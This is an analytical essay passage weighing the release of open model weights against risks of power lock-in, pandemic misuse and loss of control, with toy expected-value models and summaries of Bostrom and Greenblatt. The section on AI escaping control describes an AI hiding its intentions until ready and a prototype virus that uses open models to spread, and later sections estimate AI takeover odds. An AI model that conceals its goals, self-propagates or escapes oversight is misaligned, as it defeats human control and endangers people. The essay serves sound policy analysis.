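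If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, the developer can't withdraw it, and hosting platforms and other users have to limit the damage. Tse and colleagues list the diffusion of power among the benefits of open weights, but their zones measure only the risks of release. A model rated red before release stays with the company that trained it, and the framework sets no limit on how much power the model may give that company.

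## Which threat makes each side right?

Take again the invented developer whose finished model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Publishing at once was worth −10 and waiting a year was worth 6.4, but waiting cost only a year's use of the model. People who fear lock-in think it can cost far more. Suppose that waiting also carries a chance *c* of lock-in, which would cost society 100 units, as much as the dangerous capability would. Suppose too that publishing now would remove a share *s* of that chance. The two choices are then worth:

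- Publish now: −10 − 100*c*(1 − *s*).
- Wait a year: 6.4 − 100*c*.

Publishing is better only if *c* × *s* is more than 0.164.

| Share of the lock-in chance that publishing removes (*s*) | Publishing is better if the chance of lock-in (*c*) is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 16.4% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 25% | 66% |
| 10% | No value is high enough |

Someone who thinks publication would remove a quarter of the danger should favor it only if they put the chance of lock-in at about two in three or higher. Someone who thinks it would remove a tenth should wait even if lock-in is otherwise certain. Two people can therefore agree about how likely lock-in is and still disagree about release. Evidence that three companies dominate the market may raise *c*, the chance of lock-in, but it doesn't raise *s*, the share of the danger that publication would remove.

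With the harm from lock-in set at 100, as in this example, Davidson's rough guess of 10% for an AI-enabled coup in the United States is too low to justify publishing, whatever *s* is. But anyone who thinks permanent lock-in would be worse than a pandemic should set that harm higher. With *c* at 10% and *s* at 25%, publishing becomes better once the harm exceeds 656. For a safer model with a 5% chance of danger, waiting is only 2.6 units better before counting lock-in, so with *s* at 25% and the harm still at 100, publishing is better once *c* is above about 10%.

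Like marginal risk, *s* measures only what one release adds, so another model as strong as Kimi K3 would add little protection and little danger. A release has a negative *s* if it helps a would-be ruler more than it helps the ruler's opponents.

### Seven threats

The value of *s* depends on what people are afraid of.

| Threat | Effect of public weights | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on one supplier | Keep options open | The open model is nearly as good, and several companies can host it |
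| A government cuts off users | Keep options open, mostly for people abroad | Users have a copy and chips before the order comes |
| A head of state uses AI against institutions | Either | Opponents can run the model, and the developer would not have refused the ruler |
| A company's leaders have exclusive access during very fast progress | Keep options open, but only slightly | Open models stay close behind, and rivals have enough chips |
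| An authoritarian state takes the lead | Either | Which country's developers publish, and who has the chips |
| A small group makes a pandemic weapon | Close options | The model adds to what attackers have, and defences aren't ready |
| AI systems escape human control | Mostly close options | The model can act and copy itself without help |

Casper and colleagues reach a similar view by comparing models. Some could enable acute misuse if their developers published the weights, even with safeguards, while others could concentrate a lot of power if they stayed closed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses nearly the same wording.

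### Suppliers and cut-offs

Public weights are most useful to a business that depends on one supplier, because it can switch to a host that offers an open model. They could also limit the damage when a supplier fails. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that a failure at one of the three leading companies could affect many firms at once.

But dependence on a supplier is a much smaller loss than lock-in. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that concentration alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it has to explain why the available ways of correcting an abuse would fail. If the loss from dependence is 5 units instead of 100, and publishing removes 80% of it, the gain is 4 units. That is a good reason to publish a fairly safe model, but it is well below the 16.4 units needed in the example.

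A cut-off like the June order does more harm, but foreign users who already have a copy of the model are well protected against it. That protection could weaken if governments moved their controls from models to chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, which favours hardware controls over closing access to models, warns that controls held by a single vendor or country could recreate the dependence they are meant to limit. For example, a copy of K3 would be of little use to a hospital abroad if Washington could disable the hospital's chips.

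### Heads of state

If the weights of strong models were public, a head of state who used AI against courts, legislators or the press would face opponents with AI of their own. Those opponents could use it to audit spending or trace a disinformation campaign, and the government could not quietly end their access.

The government can download the same file, however. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), American agencies can run OpenAI's gpt-oss models on isolated classified networks, with no relationship with OpenAI and no usage policy to negotiate. Anthropic could refuse to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance because the government needed its cooperation, but the government can use a published model without its developer's cooperation. A developer's ability to refuse was never a strong check, since OpenAI signed an agreement with the government,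 with some limits, in the same month that Anthropic was shut out.

Open models also make some abuses harder to trace. A closed service can watermark everything it generates, but Tse and colleagues note that anyone who runs a model locally can leave the watermark out or train it away. This could help both a ruler's propagandists and people forging evidence against the ruler. People other than rulers might also attempt a coup. A forum post, *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos*, argues that once open models have hacking skills like those of Mythos, a smaller group could disrupt vital computer systems at the right moment, making some kinds of coup more plausible.

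So *s* could have either sign here. It is more likely to be positive where courts and opposition parties are still independent and can pay for chips, and probably negative where a ruler already controls the police and lacks only a capable model that won't refuse.

### Company leaders during very fast progress

Open weights help least against the danger that lock-in theorists fear most, a chief executive using AI to seize power. If AI automated AI research, a company four months ahead of open models could have a far more capable model, and it would also have many more chips. The executive would not publish the model that made the seizure possible, so any protection would have to come from rivals.

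Davidson and colleagues think the risk is significantly higher with a single leading project, but still serious when several companies are about equally capable, because executives or officials could misuse their positions. In the example, *s* would therefore stay below 100% even if open models caught up completely.

Open weights could do more if they are released well before research speeds up. Davidson and colleagues suggest that leaders might consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. There might be fewer such opportunities if universities, smaller companies and foreign states had years of experience with strong models. That makes *s* larger for an early release than for one made during the speed-up.

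### A foreign authoritarian lead

Whether open weights help against an authoritarian state depends on who publishes them. China's government can get Moonshot's models whether or not Moonshot publishes them, so publication mainly gives them to everyone else. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a newsletter article, estimated in July 2026 that either the gap between open and closed models or the gap between Chinese and American ones had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. If Moonshot had kept K3 closed, the gap between Chinese and American models would still have shrunk, and fewer people outside China could have used the model.

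An American company that published its best model would give China's army a model it might not otherwise have. *It Is Untenable*, which criticises forecasts such as *AI 2027* for leaving out open-source AI, asks what states with large militaries and data centres would do with open models only a year behind the frontier, especially if they feared a permanent shift in the balance of power.

Chips limit this on both sides. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot stopped accepting new K3 subscribers within days because it had run out of computing capacity. By publishing the weights, it let foreign companies serve customers it could not. A developer short of chips can gain influence abroad this way, but the weights don't give its government more computing power.

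### Pandemic weapons

Releasing a model's weights most clearly closes off options when the threat is a small group that wants to cause a pandemic, because nobody can recall the model and a very small share of its users is enough to cause one. The exceptions are models that never learned the relevant biology and models that add nothing to what attackers can already get.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that society would get a warning before AI made bioterrorism far deadlier. Most bioterrorists fail, and the median number of deaths in the attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. Alexander thinks AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. He expects governments to panic and ban open models as soon as an AI-assisted attack kills two people, so he would rather not spend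 political effort on a ban now.

He accepts that attacks may be too rare, and progress too fast, for the warning to come in time. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings, or 18 months if effectiveness doubled every two months. If attempts came every two years on average, there would be roughly an even chance of no attempt in that time. A ban would also come too late for the models already published, though these would be weaker than the ones it stopped.

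### AI that escapes human control

Alexander sees the threat of AI systems turning against people as different, because a clever system would hide its intentions until it was ready and might give no warning. Anyone can run an open model without precautions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Import AI 467* that university researchers have built a prototype computer virus that runs AI models on the machines it infects and uses them to work out how to spread. Because the models are open-weight, no developer could stop the virus by closing an account. The virus is a research prototype rather than an AI that escaped, and Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release raises the risk of losing control.

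Astral Codex Ten counts on the lag between leading and open models for protection, because if the leading companies learned to control their own AI, they would have about six months to prepare before open models caught up. *It Is Untenable* points out that this protection fails if those companies slow down for safety, since open models may then be much more dangerous. A short lag therefore helps if the threat is a company's leaders, but it leaves less time to make AI safe.

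Open weights let researchers outside the companies work on making AI safe. A developer could allow much of this work through supervised access, but it could also withdraw that access from researchers who criticize it.

### Who holds the option?

A withheld model can always become public later, but only if whoever holds it agrees. In the example, the developer publishes after a year if the model proves safe. Suppose it would do so only with probability *h*. Waiting is then worth 6.4*h* − 100*c*, and publishing now is better if

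*c* × *s* > 0.10 + 0.064*h*.

If the developer would never publish, the threshold falls from 0.164 to 0.10. With *s* at 25%, the chance of lock-in would then have to exceed 40% instead of 66%. The argument for waiting is weaker when the developer is unreliable, but it still holds because publishing this model now does more harm than good on average.

*h* is probably lowest when release would matter most. A company that is using its model to gain power has the strongest reason not to release it, so the option to release may be worth a lot to the company and almost nothing to society. Companies also decide for ordinary reasons. When asked on Reddit in early 2025, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" but that some colleagues disagreed and releasing weights wasn't its highest priority (Willison, 2025). OpenAI published gpt-oss six months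 later, and nobody outside the company could have made it do so earlier.

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) uses the term "infrastructural power" for control over what becomes open, when, and on what conditions. It warns that selective disclosure can improve a company's reputation without redistributing power. Governments can take this kind of control, as the US commerce secretary did in June when he decided who could use Mythos.

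Publishing the weights doesn't give the developer's option to society either, because once everyone can use the model, nobody can stop its use. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research considers it "unilateral and aggressive" for a company to publish a model that may help amateurs make biological weapons, unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed, representative citizens' assembly, has made the decision. Such an assembly could hold the option on society's behalf only if the developer had to obey it and could not destroy or hide the weights.

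### Bostrom's analysis of openness

Two writers have tried to weigh several of these threats together. Nick Bostrom did so in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He used "openness" to mean the prompt publication of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas rather than weights, and he judged it by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to design AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that whoever has powerful AI uses it for the common good.

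He expected openness to make the race to build superhuman AI closer, with these results:

- **Pausing.** If the last piece of safety work took six months, a developer with a narrow lead would have to skip it or let a less careful rival overtake.
- **Safe but slow AI.** If a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead could afford to use it.
- **Monopoly.** One developer would be less likely to become powerful enough to keep the benefits of AI for itself.
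- **Global coordination.** The world would be less likely to form what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

Bostrom thought openness made the control problem worse. On the political problem, he welcomed the lower chance of monopoly but judged the overall effect negative for anyone who mainly wants to prevent human extinction or a similar catastrophe, largely because a world without a singleton might have no way to stop someone from releasing an engineered germ. He pointed out that a singleton need not be a dictatorship, since it could represent many people's wishes. But someone worried about lock-in will see it as the form of government hardest to remove if it went wrong.

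He was less sure who would win a more open race. In a simple model in his notes, a developer needs a certain number of key ideas to build advanced AI. If a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding any one of them in time, a group of ten has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If both must find five ideas, the group is about 11,700 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If four of the five are already public, the group is only 6.5 times as likely to succeed. Openness would then help a small group that found the last idea. But if chips were the bottleneck, openness would favour those who already have wealth and power, because they can buy the most chips.

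The idea that openness creates rival developers made more sense in 2017 than it does now. Scott Alexander was one of several people who objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open. He now says they didn't know about the role of compute and assumed that advanced AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with a copy could become a leading developer. People with today's open weights can use a model but can't improve on it in the same way, which he finds less frightening. This limit removes part of the fear of openness, but it also means that open weights create fewer real rivals to the leader.

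In *Clopen AI* (2016), a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the AI-safety researcher Victoria Krakovna argued that people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create human-level AI and decide its values. This objection applies to Bostrom's case for a large lead, which works only if the leader is careful. A company with a six-month lead could use it to take control instead of finishing its safety work.

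Bostrom suggested that developers could be open early, when openness has few drawbacks, and become closed as AI approached the dangerous stage. But he noted that if a developer can reverse its policy of openness, the policy "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI". Publishing weights is a slightly stronger commitment, but it covers only the versions already released.

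### Greenblatt's estimate

In June 2025, Greenblatt estimated that releasing open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than keeping such models closed behind good safeguards.

Most of the figure comes from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. Greenblatt put the death toll of Covid-19 at about 30 million and thought these models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his higher figure requires a larger increase or some pandemics worse than Covid. He estimated the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were that large.

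He still thought release was probably better overall, because open weights help outsiders do safety research and show the public what AI can do. He believed this would reduce the risk of an AI takeover, and that greater public awareness would also make a coup by people less likely. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average across all outcomes. For a population of 8 billion, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. Reducing that total by one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 people.

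Nobody can measure an effect that small, and it could turn out to be harmful. Greenblatt accepted that open weights also help people outside the companies make AI more capable, which he thought was probably harmful. If that harm were slightly larger than the benefit to safety research, release would cause deaths in both ways.

One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with small ones, so publishing only small models would keep most of the research benefit, and these would become dangerous later. Greenblatt expected large models to become more useful for research as the tools improved. Another reader doubted that many terrorists try to kill as many people as possible, since they pass up simpler ways to do a lot of damage. Greenblatt agreed that this reduced the risk substantially but thought a few slightly competent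 attempts would be enough to justify his estimates, which were already low. The later laboratory trial, in which novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than those without it, is a reason to lower his estimate for models from 2025, but it is much less reassuring about their successors.

He advised against campaigning for release, because it would mean many deaths for an uncertain benefit, and against campaigning to stop it, because that would use up political goodwill on a fight he didn't think was worth winning. He still wanted companies to remove virology from the training data, support screening of DNA orders and keep their existing safety promises. He expected to oppose release once models could make AI research about one and a half times as fast, or could copy and sustain themselves without human help.

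Two months later he applied the same reasoning to gpt-oss. He guessed that its release would cause about 2,000 additional deaths, far fewer than 100,000, partly because other developers were already publishing similar models. He tentatively supported the release but was reluctant to endorse it strongly because of the deaths he expected.
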